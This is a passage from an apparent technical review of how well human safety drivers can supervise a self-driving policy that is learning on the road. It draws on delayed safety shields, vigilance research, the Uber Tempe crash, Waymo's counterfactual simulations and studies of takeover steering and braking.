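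With a delay of δ steps, the shield has to check the action at step n using states observed only up to step n − δ. It has a record of the actions taken since then, but not of how the environment responded to them. The car could therefore be in any of several states, and the next action has to be safe in all of them. In one of the models, a pedestrian can walk one metre in half a second. If the delay is three half-second steps, a pedestrian who was two metres from the car's path in the latest data may already be standing in it.

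The delay also means that what the shield observes now cannot affect any action until δ steps later, so the actions in between are in effect already fixed. Kendall's car took about ten steps a second, so if the policy started to turn towards the kerb, a supervisor with a response time of 1.14 seconds could not change the next eleven or so actions.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues define the controllability of a state as the longest delay under which an agent starting in that state can still stay safe. Their algorithm starts with no delay and works upwards. If an agent starting in a state can't stay safe with a delay of one step, it can't with two, so the algorithm discards that state before considering the longer delay. This saves a great deal of computation, because the work needed to solve the problem directly grows exponentially with the delay.

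The same measure works for the steering example if the policy's steering counts as a move by the environment, because a safety driver can't check it in advance. Suppose the policy never steers a curve with a radius below 20 metres. At 10 km/h, the driver can wait up to 1.61 seconds before correcting a car with a 1-metre margin, so the car's controllability is three half-second steps. At 50 km/h, its controllability is zero.

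Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested their shields in CARLA, a driving simulator, with an automated driver they had made more reckless. They varied the delay from zero to three steps of 0.5 seconds each. In one scenario, two cars approached a junction without traffic lights, and the shield had to avoid a collision however the other car accelerated or braked. With no delay, the shield braked continuously until the danger had passed. With longer delays, it braked earlier and often switched on and off several times, because it prepared for worst-case behaviour that often didn't happen. In a second scenario, with pedestrians at a crossing, longer delays also led to earlier braking.

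The shields avoided collisions in every case tested, helped by the designers' pessimistic models, which overestimated the car's acceleration and underestimated its braking. Even so, in the pedestrian scenario the car occasionally entered a state for which the model had no safe action, because positions and speeds were rounded to a coarse grid. No violation followed, but the shields' safety guarantee depends on how good the model is.

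The shield's guarantee holds only if the data never arrive later than the chosen δ. The analogy with a person fails here because engineers can often put a firm limit on the delay of a sensor or a network, but human response time has no such limit. If the designers allow 1.5 seconds, a two-second response falls outside the guarantee, but if they allow enough time for almost every possible response, the car can barely move. For a human supervisor, controllability can therefore give only the probability that this particular response will be fast enough, which is p_t in the formula for the harm rate.

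In other respects, people do better than the analogy suggests. A driver can concentrate on what is likely, while a delayed shield has to prepare for everything that might have happened since its last observation. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. People also respond faster when a situation is urgent, whereas a sensor's delay is the same regardless of urgency.

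### The cost of intervening early

A supervisor who can't respond faster can still respond to smaller signs of trouble, much as the delayed shields braked earlier. This caution reduced the shields' performance. Cano Córdoba and colleagues also ran them in a grid world, where a robot collected treasure while a child chased it. A three-step delay raised the average number of interventions from 91 to 122 in 2,000 steps and cut the robot's score from 42.5 to 26.8. The shield had to keep the robot further from the child's last observed position, so some treasure became harder to reach.

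A safety driver faces the same trade-off with a wobbling car. Suppose harmless exploration pushes the car off its line by normally distributed amounts with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. A driver who intervenes only at 50 centimetres will interrupt about 1% of these harmless wobbles. But on the 20-metre curve at 10 km/h, the car reaches 50 centimetres at the moment the correction has to take effect, so the driver has no time to respond.

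If the driver intervenes at 20 centimetres instead, 0.59 seconds remain, and the driver interrupts about a third of the harmless wobbles. At 10 centimetres, the driver has 0.89 seconds, roughly the average response time to the red stop sign, but interrupts more than 60% of the harmless wobbles. These proportions may be too high, because a driver who can feel the wheel turn has a better signal than the car's position alone. But as long as harmless and dangerous actions look alike at the start, intervening early enough to stop the dangerous ones will also mean interrupting some harmless ones.

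We cannot tell from field records how many early interventions are necessary. The US Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) examines California's 2022 and 2023 reports on cars with automated driving systems. Human drivers initiated 86% of the disengagements on average, some out of caution, and testers gave distinct descriptions in only 4% of the reports.

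Earlier California data, which Banerjee and colleagues analysed, contain one accident for every 127 disengagements. The drivers may have failed in more than one in 127 dangerous situations, because many of the disengagements may have involved no danger. But some of the accidents had little to do with how quickly the test driver reacted, as when another motorist ran into the back of a car that was edging into a junction.

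Developers can directly adjust how cautious an automatic filter is. Saunders and colleagues trained a classifier to imitate the human overseer's decisions to block actions. They suggest starting with a threshold so cautious that it blocks many harmless actions, then relaxing it gradually until the agent can learn the task. A safety driver could follow a similar plan, but can't set an exact threshold and may not be equally cautious from one hour to the next.

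Early stops reduce exploration, and how much this matters depends on the task. They did no damage in Kendall's simulated lane-following, but they would matter more if the policy had to learn a manoeuvre that looks dangerous at first, such as moving towards another lane to pass a parked van.

Driving more slowly eases the dilemma. At 5 km/h, the driver can wait until the car is 20 centimetres off its line and still have about 1.2 seconds to correct the 20-metre curve. But slower driving also gives the policy less experience per hour. Saunders and colleagues slowed their games down for the overseer, who still needed 0.8 seconds on average to process each observation in Pong. They warn that such slowing could make learning impractically slow. On a public road, the vehicles around the supervised car also keep their usual speed.

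## Does the supervisor stay alert as the policy improves?

Even a driver who can correct a swerve within a second has to be watching when it happens. Early in training the driver almost certainly will be, because the car makes mistakes often. Once the policy has driven well for hours, the driver has little reason to keep watching. The supervisor's chance of recognising an unsafe action in time, p_t, may therefore fall as the policy improves.

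### The valley of degraded supervision

*Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Osyk, 2019) sets out what a developer must show to argue that a supervised road test is safe. The supervisor must be alert and respond to a failure in time, and must then manage it adequately. These conditions correspond to p_t and p_c in the harm-rate formula. The developer must also show that the failure profile is one people can supervise effectively, which means that a policy can fail too rarely to be supervised well.

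They distinguish five regions, according to how often the car fails:

- If the car tries to leave the road every few seconds, the supervisor should end the test. Such a car does not belong on a public road.
- If it fails fairly often but mostly works, the supervisor expects trouble within seconds or minutes and stays attentive. The main risks are a badly executed correction and, eventually, fatigue.
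- If it fails infrequently, the supervisor may lose focus and respond late or wrongly. This is the "valley of degraded supervision", where failures are common enough to matter and too rare to keep anyone alert.
- If it fails very infrequently, even a rather disengaged driver can keep the overall risk acceptable, especially if the car detects most of its own failures and gives early warning.
- If it almost never fails, the supervisor is there in case that belief turns out to be wrong. Nobody can easily find out how well the supervisor would then perform.

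Koopman and Osyk illustrate this with hypothetical curves of supervisor performance. On the more pessimistic curve, the test car at some stage becomes more dangerous than an ordinary car with a human driver. They warn developers against relaxing supervision as the car improves, because supervisors need more help staying vigilant when the technology goes from immature to moderately mature.

Under the harm-rate formula, total risk can rise while a policy improves. The numbers in this table are invented, and p_c stays at 0.99 throughout.

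| Average time between unsafe actions | p_t | Share of unsafe actions that end in harm | Harms per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 0.999 | 1.1% | 110 |
| 1 hour | 0.99 | 2.0% | 20 |
| 10 hours | 0.70 | 31% | 31 |
| 100 hours | 0.50 | 51% | 5 |
| 10,000 hours | 0.40 | 60% | 0.06 |

Between the second and third rows, the policy becomes ten times safer, but the harm rate rises by half because the supervisor lets through about fifteen times the share of unsafe actions.

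Declining alertness could make an improving policy do more harm, but only over a limited range of error rates, because no supervisor can let through more than 100% of unsafe actions. If a supervisor lets through 2% when the policy errs once an hour, that share can grow at most fifty-fold. Once the policy errs less than once in 50 hours, it does less harm than it did at one error an hour, even with the supervisor asleep. Whether harm rises at all before that point depends on how sharply real supervisors' performance declines as the policy improves.

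### Watching for something that rarely happens

Research on sustained watching began with British radar operators in the Second World War. The psychologist Norman Mackworth imitated their work with a clock-like dial whose pointer jumped forward about once a second and occasionally, at irregular intervals, made a double jump. Participants watched the dial, typically for two hours, and pressed a button when they saw a double jump. Mackworth reported in 1948 that their accuracy had dropped noticeably after half an hour, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Radar operators lost about 10 to 15% of their efficiency in 30 minutes, and the air force cut their shifts sharply.

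Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, looked for the same decline in a simulated automated car. Participants spent 40 minutes watching the road for hazards that the automation might not detect. They detected 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), and they reacted more slowly. They also found the task demanding and stressful.

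The same researchers asked 60 drivers to distinguish cars that had stopped safely at junctions from cars that had stopped dangerously, intruding into the lane. Accuracy fell by between 7 and 21% over 40 minutes (Rice University, 2019). The starting level is even more worrying for a safety filter. The success rate in the first ten minutes was at best close to 88%, so fresh drivers who knew what to look for still missed about one hazard in eight. These figures probably understate p_t for a steering error, because drivers should notice their own car swerving more easily than another car parked slightly too far forward.

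Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues tested drivers on real roads in cars from four manufacturers for *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*. According to the *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems*, vigilance fell further when the car handled steering and speed than when people drove manually, and the size of the effect differed significantly between cars. Greenlee, Delucia and Newton (2024) also found a more severe decline with automation in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*. In *Underload on the Road*, a review of this research, McWilliams and Ward (2021) point to the monotony of motorway driving and how little the driver has to do.

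People also miss more targets because targets are rare, apart from any effect of time. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues gave people a task like searching X-rays of baggage. The searchers missed 7% of targets when half the bags contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, asked whether people are less prone to this error when the hazard is more dangerous. They reanalysed five online experiments in which licensed drivers saw a third of a second of dashcam footage and judged whether it showed a hazard that required an immediate response. In most of the experiments, hazards appeared in half the clips in one session and in 4% of them in another. Drivers missed hazards about twice as often when hazards were rare. When drivers got feedback after every clip, this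 held even for the quarter of hazards that other drivers had rated most dangerous. The effect was smaller without feedback.

Song and Wolfe think the effect comes mainly from how people decide. When hazards are rare, a scene has to look more dangerous before people call it a hazard. If safety drivers do the same, they will intervene later as the policy improves. On the 20-metre curve at 10 km/h, a driver who waits until the car is 30 centimetres off its line instead of 20 has 0.36 seconds left to make the correction instead of 0.59.

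People may also respond more slowly when hazards are rare. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants responded in 0.28 seconds on average when every clip contained a hazard, and in 1.67 seconds in a comparable condition where half the clips did. The two figures come from separate experiments, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

These effects are too small on their own to make total risk rise as the policy improves. When hazards drop from half the clips to 4%, they become 12.5 times rarer while misses per hazard only double, so the total number of missed hazards would fall to about a sixth. In the baggage task, targets became fifty times rarer and misses only about four times more likely. Total risk would rise only if supervisors' performance declined much faster than these participants' did.

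That could happen on the road. A maturing policy may go hours between unsafe actions, making them far rarer than one clip in 25 or even one in 100. The participants also had to answer after every clip, so they could hardly stop looking at the screen. A safety driver can look away from the road without consequence until the car needs help.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds before the crash from the car's data and an inward-facing camera.

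| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 s | The operator looks down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone |
| 5.6 s | The car's radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.6 s | The classification changes several times between "vehicle" and "other", then to "bicycle" |
| 3.9 s | The car comes out of a curve, and an attentive driver would normally have Herzberg in view |
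| 1.2 s | The software predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second |
| About 1 s | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 s | An alert sounds as the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | The operator turns the wheel |
| 0 s | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

The software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the classification, so it could not detect that Herzberg was moving across the road. It also did not account for pedestrians who crossed outside a crosswalk. Uber's engineers had built in the one-second delay because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the car would only slow gradually and sound an alert, and Uber relied on the operator to take any further action.

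Uber's system also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever it drove the car. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming its sensors worked ideally. The factory system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. Trained test drivers in California took an average of 1.14 seconds to take over after a prompt, so an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to catch this failure, even allowing some extra time to notice her without a prompt.

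But the operator's phone was streaming a television show. She spent 34% of the time looking down while the car was moving on public roads. One of those looks lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road a lap earlier. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She had completed Uber's three-week training, driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and received a performance reward a few months before.

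About 19 minutes before the crash, the car alerted the operator that its automated system was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She could take over when alerted, but the car did not alert her to Herzberg in the road until it was too late.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency. Automation complacency is people's tendency to monitor an automated system less carefully when it seldom fails. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

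The Tempe crash supports the idea that supervisors can disengage completely, which the laboratory studies could not test. It fits the valley less well. Templeton's *Safety Drivers for Robocars* (2018) mentions reports that Uber's cars needed help about once every 13 miles, or a little less than once per 11-mile lap of the Tempe route. If that is right, the operator had regular reminders that the car was imperfect. But many of them may have concerned harmless faults, and a supervisor who deals with a string of those could learn that watching makes little difference.

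### Evidence that supervisors can stay alert

Some researchers doubt that Mackworth's clock is very relevant to driving. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) found little overlap between the vigilance decrement and the tasks used to study driver vigilance. They also found major differences between simulator and road experiments, and called for studies with more features of real driving.

Fridman, Brown and colleagues (2019) provide some of the best evidence from real driving in *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*. They recorded people driving their own Teslas equipped with Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but which the driver must supervise. The drivers used it for about a third of their miles. After examining thousands of occasions on which Autopilot was switched off, the researchers concluded that the drivers stayed "functionally vigilant", meaning that they used the system a lot and still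 paid enough attention to take over when the situation became difficult.

That result is evidence against a general claim that people cannot supervise a car. It is weaker evidence about rare lapses, because a study of ordinary driving may record thousands of good takeovers and no disastrous misses. The NTSB identified driver inattention and overreliance on automation in the crashes of two partially automated cars, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. Even if most drivers are vigilant most of the time, a few lapses can cause nearly all the harm.

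Tesla owners could also choose where to use Autopilot and turn it off where they had learned not to trust it. A safety driver has to let an exploring policy continue in difficult places, since it needs the practice. But an exploring policy makes more visible mistakes, which may help hold the driver's attention.

The collision records of test fleets can seem reassuring. Uber's cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, and a pedestrian vandalised it in two more. In one of the remaining two, the car struck a bent post in a bicycle lane. In the other, the operator swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked one.

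Such a record can't show that supervision prevents deaths, because deaths are rare in ordinary driving. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, or about 560,000 miles. Templeton puts the rate for human drivers at about one fatality in 80 million miles. A supervised fleet would have to drive about 240 million miles without a death before we could be 95% confident that it matched that rate. The software in these cars was also much further developed than a policy in its first hours of training.

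Templeton defends supervised testing by comparing it to teaching a teenager to drive. Society lets novices drive on public roads beside an adult, who often has a second brake pedal, and accepts some risk so that the novices can become competent. Supervised testing has a wider benefit than one teenager's lessons, because every car in a fleet can use what one test car learns.

He also shows that a supervisor can become less reliable without making the combined system more dangerous. A safety driver might miss one incident in 100, in 1,000 or in 100,000. If a car needs help every 13 miles and the driver misses one incident in 100,000, there is an accident about every 1.3 million miles. If a car needs help every 80,000 miles, a figure Google's project once reported, and the driver misses one incident in 100, there is an accident every 8 million miles. The second combination is about six times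 safer even though its driver is a thousand times less reliable.

Templeton accepts that supervising a robot is harder than instructing a learner, because it goes on for so long and the supervisor grows complacent as the robot improves. He suggests, though not from measured data, that there may be a "valley of danger" in which a system is good enough to cause complacency but still needs supervision. He argues that drivers rarely forget to brake with ordinary cruise control because they have to adjust it every few miles.

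An exploring policy is most like a learner driver at the beginning, when both make frequent mistakes and the supervisor expects them. The comparison fits less well later. An instructor can tell a learner what to do at the next junction and has a fair idea of what beginners find difficult, but a learned policy takes no verbal advice and may fail on an easy stretch of road.

A policy that learns quickly might become reliable before its supervisor's attention declines. The better policy in Kendall's trial needed 15 minutes of training to drive its whole test road, while the vigilance decrement usually takes about half an hour to appear. Policies for busy streets would take far longer to train, and an update could damage a skill after weeks of good driving. The failure rate would then jump back to its earlier level, while the supervisor would still be as inattentive as they had become during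 those weeks.

Exploration noise could raise or lower the supervisor's alertness. It makes small errors frequent, and frequent errors keep people attentive in the laboratory. But if nearly every wobble corrects itself, the supervisor may learn to ignore wobbles and fail to intervene when one continues towards the kerb.

### Keeping the supervisor alert

Developers have tried several ways to prevent lapses, and Uber changed most of them after the crash. The NTSB said a second operator and real-time attention monitoring begin to address Uber's poor oversight, but it gave no measurements of how much they improve detection.

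Google pioneered putting two people in its test cars. One watches the road while the other mainly monitors the software but can also watch the road for a few seconds. Templeton adds that having company makes the work less boring. Uber put two operators in each car until the autumn of 2017, when a simpler tablet for noting events allowed it to use one per car and run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two.

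If the driver misses 10% of unsafe actions and a second operator independently catches half of those, the crew misses 5%. Real crews would probably gain less, because both people have sat through the same hours of good driving. If the second operator can only shout a warning, they also have to notice the danger before the driver can start to respond. A warning might have been quick enough in Tempe, but not for a swerve that leaves half a second to react. A second operator may help more by discouraging the driver from watching television, and the NTSB described the second operator as a reminder of the driver's responsibilities.

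Before the Tempe crash, Uber let operators drive for up to 10 hours, with a compulsory break after at most 4.5 hours. Afterwards it limited time in the driver's seat to 4 hours per shift, with a break after 2. The new limits should reduce fatigue, but 2 hours is still much longer than the 30 to 40 minutes in which researchers see vigilance fall. The limits would not have helped in Tempe, where the operator had been driving for about 45 minutes and the NTSB ruled out fatigue as a factor.

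Uber's cars already had cameras facing the operator, but managers rarely looked at the recordings unless someone reported a possible violation. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Its new cameras sound a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor.

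A chime can sound too late to prevent a crash. The Tempe operator looked down six seconds before impact, so a chime with a three-second limit on looking away would have sounded with three seconds left. To stop in time, she would have had to be braking fully about one second after the chime. Reports of her earlier glances would probably have been more useful, because they would have given managers a reason to take her off the road.

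Cameras are also better at detecting where people look than what they notice. Some drivers in Victor's test-track experiments were looking straight at the object when they hit it. Software that infers distraction from glances and driving data is not yet reliable either. The preface to the special issue reports a test of four such algorithms. They identified the driver's state correctly only about half the time when drivers were not distracted, and one fell to 30% when distraction was high.

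Before the crash, Uber's operators already practised emergency manoeuvres on a closed course with motorised dummies as pedestrians, some of them jaywalking. They also learned to hold their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake. The new programme requires at least 30 hours of instruction and evaluation, with more on distraction and the system's limits. Such training can teach people how to respond, but knowing about the problem may not keep them attentive. In one of the experiments that Song and Wolfe reanalysed, half the participants heard beforehand that people tend to miss rare hazards, and this tendency was just as strong in them as in the others.

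Templeton recommends measuring how often safety drivers miss an incident, on the road or in a simulator. This takes longer as the policy improves, because failures become rarer. To show with 95% confidence that a driver misses fewer than one failure in 100, a developer needs about 300 failures without a miss. If the policy fails once every ten hours, that takes 3,000 hours of supervised driving. Staging failures every few minutes would shorten the test, but failures that frequent would also keep the driver alert.

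## When the supervisor intervenes, is the intervention correct?

An alert driver who sees an error in time must still correct it. Koopman and Osyk include failed corrections in the total failure rate of a supervised test car, and the harm-rate formula accounts for them through p_c.

An intervention can go wrong in three ways. The supervisor may choose the wrong manoeuvre, such as swerving into an occupied lane when braking would have been enough. They may choose the right manoeuvre but execute it badly, for example by steering away from the kerb so hard that the car crosses the centre line. Or they may intervene when the policy would have handled the situation safely, and create a new danger.

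The harm-rate formula leaves out needless interventions, but a second term can include them:

harm rate = rate of unsafe actions × (1 − p_t × p_c) + rate of needless interventions × q

Here q is the probability that a needless intervention causes harm. If a policy takes one unsafe action every 100 hours and 3% of these end in harm, it causes 0.3 harms per 1,000 hours. If the supervisor also steps in needlessly once an hour and q is one in 1,000, those interventions add 1 harm per 1,000 hours, more than three times as many.

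We don't know that q is that high. Nine companies reported 2,578 disengagements in California for 2016, and none resulted in an accident, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*. With 95% confidence, the accident rate is below about one in 860 disengagements, so it could still be one in 1,000.

### The Waymo motorcycle collision

On the morning of 19 October 2018, a Waymo car was driving itself at about 21 mph along El Camino Real in Mountain View, California. A box truck was blocking two lanes, and a car on the left began to move into the Waymo car's lane to get around the truck. The test driver took control as a precaution and started to change into the lane on the right. A motorcycle travelling at about 28 mph had just entered that lane to overtake. It collided with the right rear corner of the Waymo car, and the rider went to hospital. Waymo gave this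 account in the California DMV's *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2018).

In Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018), the company's chief executive wrote that the driver reacted quickly to avoid what he thought would be a collision but did not see the motorcyclist. He added that the software was tracking both the merging car and the motorcycle, and would have avoided a collision by slowing down and moving slightly within its lane. Waymo based that claim on its own simulation, and TechHQ's *Human crashes robot-driven car* objected that the company had released no data that would let anyone prove or disprove it.

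If the simulation is right, the driver intervened needlessly and chose the wrong manoeuvre. If it is wrong, the driver may have needed to intervene, but changing lanes was still a poor choice if braking would have worked. At 21 mph, a car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 6 metres. Braking also has risks. In the earlier collision, a Waymo test driver braked for a pedestrian and the vehicle behind hit the car.

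The driver probably went wrong because he didn't know what was in the lane beside him. Drivers who plan a lane change check the mirror first. This driver was watching a car on his left and had no reason to plan a move to the right until he made it. The motorcycle had only just left the space behind him, so even a recent glance could have shown the right lane empty.

### Taking over a moving car

Manual drivers have chosen their current speed and steering angle, so they have a good idea of what the car will do next. A supervisor who takes over inherits both from the policy, often just after it has made a mistake. *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* (Li, Xuan and Li, 2023) divides a takeover into reaction, control and recovery, and a quick reaction doesn't guarantee good control.

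Suppose a car is travelling at 10 km/h, 1 metre from the kerb, when the policy steers it towards the kerb on a curve of 20-metre radius. If the supervisor's correction takes effect after 1.14 seconds, the average for California's test drivers, the car has moved only 25 centimetres sideways but already points 9 degrees towards the kerb. If the supervisor only straightens the wheel, the car keeps that heading and reaches the kerb 1.7 seconds later. To recover, the supervisor has to steer the other way and straighten the wheel when the car is parallel to the lane. If they steer back twice as sharply as the policy did and hold the wheel there for half a second too long, the car ends up pointing 8 degrees towards the oncoming lane.

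The right amount of steering also depends on speed. On a curve of a given radius, sideways acceleration grows with the square of the speed. If the policy has sped up from 40 to 50 km/h since the supervisor last steered, the same turn of the wheel produces about 56% more sideways acceleration. Mole, Markkula and colleagues explain in *Drivers Fail to Calibrate to Optic Flow Speed Changes During Automated Driving* that people keep their steering calibrated to changes in speed while they drive manually, but automation may interrupt this calibration.

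In *Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles*, Russell, Harbott and colleagues studied a related problem by having 22 drivers make lane changes in a real car on a test track. For some of them, the researchers changed how far the road wheels turned for a given turn of the steering wheel. Harbott told Popular Science's *New study* that when the steering became more sensitive, drivers overshot the first big manoeuvre and then oscillated. After the car drove them back to the start with the original steering restored, they understeered. Nisky, another of the researchers, explained in ISRAEL21c's *Steering an autonomous car may put you on road to disaster* that even people who know about such a change may have to learn through experience how to steer.

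IOL's *Retaking control of autonomous cars is tricky* reports that the errors were not large enough to send anyone off the course, and a test car's steering ratio wouldn't normally change during a shift. But Electronic Specifier's *Human steering behaviour in autonomous cars* reports that drivers also needed time to adjust after changes in speed, which a policy makes all the time. Kendall's safety driver had some protection because they drove the car back to the centre of the lane after every episode, which gave them recent practice that a driver who has not steered for two hours lacks.

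It can also be unclear for a moment who is driving. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, examined 6,206 takeovers on real roads from recordings of 364 drivers using driver assistance. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began before the system disengaged. The median overlap was 0.08 seconds. The confusion could last longer with the accelerator, which in some cars overrides the automation without switching it off. A driver who thinks pressing it has ended automated driving could be surprised when the system resumes control.

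### How well drivers steer and brake

Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, studied steering errors much like those an exploring policy makes. In a driving simulator, the automated car began to drift off a bend without an alert, sometimes slowly and sometimes fast. Drivers took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel, then steered back.

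Drivers steered more sharply when they had less time left before the car would leave the road. In the fitted model, halving the time left made the first turn of the wheel about 80% larger. Drivers usually followed this turn with smaller corrections. When they were distracted by also having to listen for target letters, they took over later and, for the same time left, turned the wheel about 12% less.

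Drivers left the road in only 0.25% of trials, but the simulator treated the car as a single point, so half of a real car could have been over the edge in a trial that counted as a success. Drivers also faced some steering error in every 15-second trial, and the right response was always to steer back. Mole and colleagues' model of response times still predicts high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures.

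Even good braking takes time to improve a dangerous situation. Wang and Zhou measured time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the lowest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before.

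This does not mean that 78.5% of drivers braked badly. If a car closes at speed c on a vehicle that is a distance s ahead and moving at constant speed, it must decelerate at c²/2s or more to avoid a collision. But Wang and Zhou show that time to collision starts to rise only when the deceleration exceeds c²/s, twice that minimum. With a closing speed of 10 metres per second and a gap of 40 metres, a driver who brakes at 2 metres per second squared avoids the collision, although time to collision falls at first. Most drivers in the study braked harder than the minimum required at that moment.

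### Braking or swerving

The right manoeuvre depends partly on speed. Suppose the tyres can accelerate the car at 7 metres per second squared in any direction. Stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. Moving 2 metres sideways and straightening up takes about 1.07 seconds at any speed, so swerving distance grows only in proportion to speed. Stopping therefore takes less distance than swerving below about 54 km/h and more above it. At the Waymo car's 21 mph (34 km/h), stopping takes 6 metres and swerving takes 10. At 70 km/h, stopping takes 27 metres and swerving takes 21, if the space beside the car is free.

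Drivers sometimes fail to act and sometimes take the wrong action. On Pipkorn's test track, where cars travelled at up to 70 km/h, about half the drivers who hit the object never steered. The Uber operator who swerved away from an oncoming vehicle avoided it but hit a parked one. In the simulator study *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers braked in over 55% of takeovers in critical car-following scenarios and accelerated in under 30%. These figures don't measure whether the driver's action was correct. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* measures this more directly, counting a driver's decision as incorrect if the first steering movement of more than 2 degrees is away from the free lane.

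### Simulating what would have happened

To judge whether an intervention was necessary, a developer needs to know what the car would have done without it. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo estimates this with counterfactual ("what if") simulation.

The simulation starts from the car's recorded position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover. Waymo feeds the recorded sensor data to the software version the car was running and calculates where the car would have gone. At first, other road users follow their recorded paths. If the simulated car never overlaps with any of them, Waymo counts no contact. If it does, Waymo replaces the other road user's recorded path with one from a model of how people avoid collisions. The modelled person notices the unexpected event, takes some time to respond, then brakes or swerves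 within human limits.

The second simulation is necessary because people react to what the car does. In one of Waymo's examples, the software starts to slow for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross. The operator takes over and drives on, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. If the simulated car slows while that driver keeps to the recorded path, the simulation shows a rear-end collision that a real driver would probably have avoided.

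Waymo applied this method to 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators around Phoenix in 2019. In more than 99.9% of disengagements, the simulation showed no contact. Most of these takeovers were not mistakes, since only a tiny fraction of disengagements were related to safety. In 27 cases, the simulation showed a contact that did not happen on the road, where the operator had taken over. In two more, the car had a contact after the takeover, but the simulated contact was moderately worse.

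The cars had 19 real contacts with an operator on board, so on these figures the operators prevented 27 of 46 potential contacts, or 59%. We can't treat that as p_t × p_c, because in 13 of the 19 another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo car, which a supervisor can do little to prevent. The calculation also counts the contacts operators prevented without subtracting any they caused.

The results depend heavily on the assumed behaviour of other people. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), correctly understanding how people would have reacted is critical to knowing whether a collision would have occurred. Real drivers vary, but the published results use a single response for each situation. At 50 km/h, a driver who responds 0.15 seconds later than the model travels another 2 metres before braking, which could turn a near miss into a collision.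 Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some simulated collisions might not have happened, and that a distracted driver might have caused others that the simulation missed. They suggest assigning probabilities to a range of responses instead.

In one simulated head-on collision, a car was coming the wrong way down the Waymo car's lane at night. The simulated Waymo car stopped before impact, but Waymo assumed that the other driver was badly impaired or tired and would not swerve. If Waymo had assumed an alert driver, the supervisor's takeover might have looked unnecessary.

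Waymo's later data from cars without an operator avoid this problem. *Interpreting Safety Outcomes* (Favaro, Victor and colleagues, 2023) reports 20 contacts in the first million miles with no operator, all observed on the road rather than simulated. Waymo still uses counterfactual simulation, along with other evidence, to assess new software before release.

An exploring policy makes the simulation less certain, because its actions depend partly on random noise. The developer would have to repeat the simulation with many noise sequences to estimate how often the car would have caused harm. They would also need to save the policy after every update, so that the simulation could use the version that was driving at the time.

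### Unpractised recoveries and simple stops

Exploration can also take the car into states that a competent driver never enters. A driver with years of experience at holding a lane may never have had to recover after a policy turned the wheel sharply towards the kerb at 50 km/h. A 20-metre curve at that speed can need more grip than the tyres have, so the car may skid, and the driver may have to steer and brake in ways that everyday driving never requires.

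Developers could let supervisors practise on a closed course, with software that adds steering errors at random moments. Mole and colleagues' drivers practised in much the same way in the simulator. Russell and colleagues' results suggest that practice would help more than a briefing, because their drivers had to learn the changed steering by using it. But trainers can include only the kinds of error they think of, and a policy may make others.

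The supervisor needs much less skill if one action is nearly always right, as braking was for Kendall's slow car on its empty road. At 10 km/h, a car braking at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 55 centimetres, and one braking half as hard stops in 1.1 metres. A needless stop endangers nobody if there is no one behind. In these conditions, p_c should be close to 1 and q close to 0. This changes if a vehicle is following closely, because the supervisor then has to consider it before braking.

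## What happened when people supervised policies as they learned?

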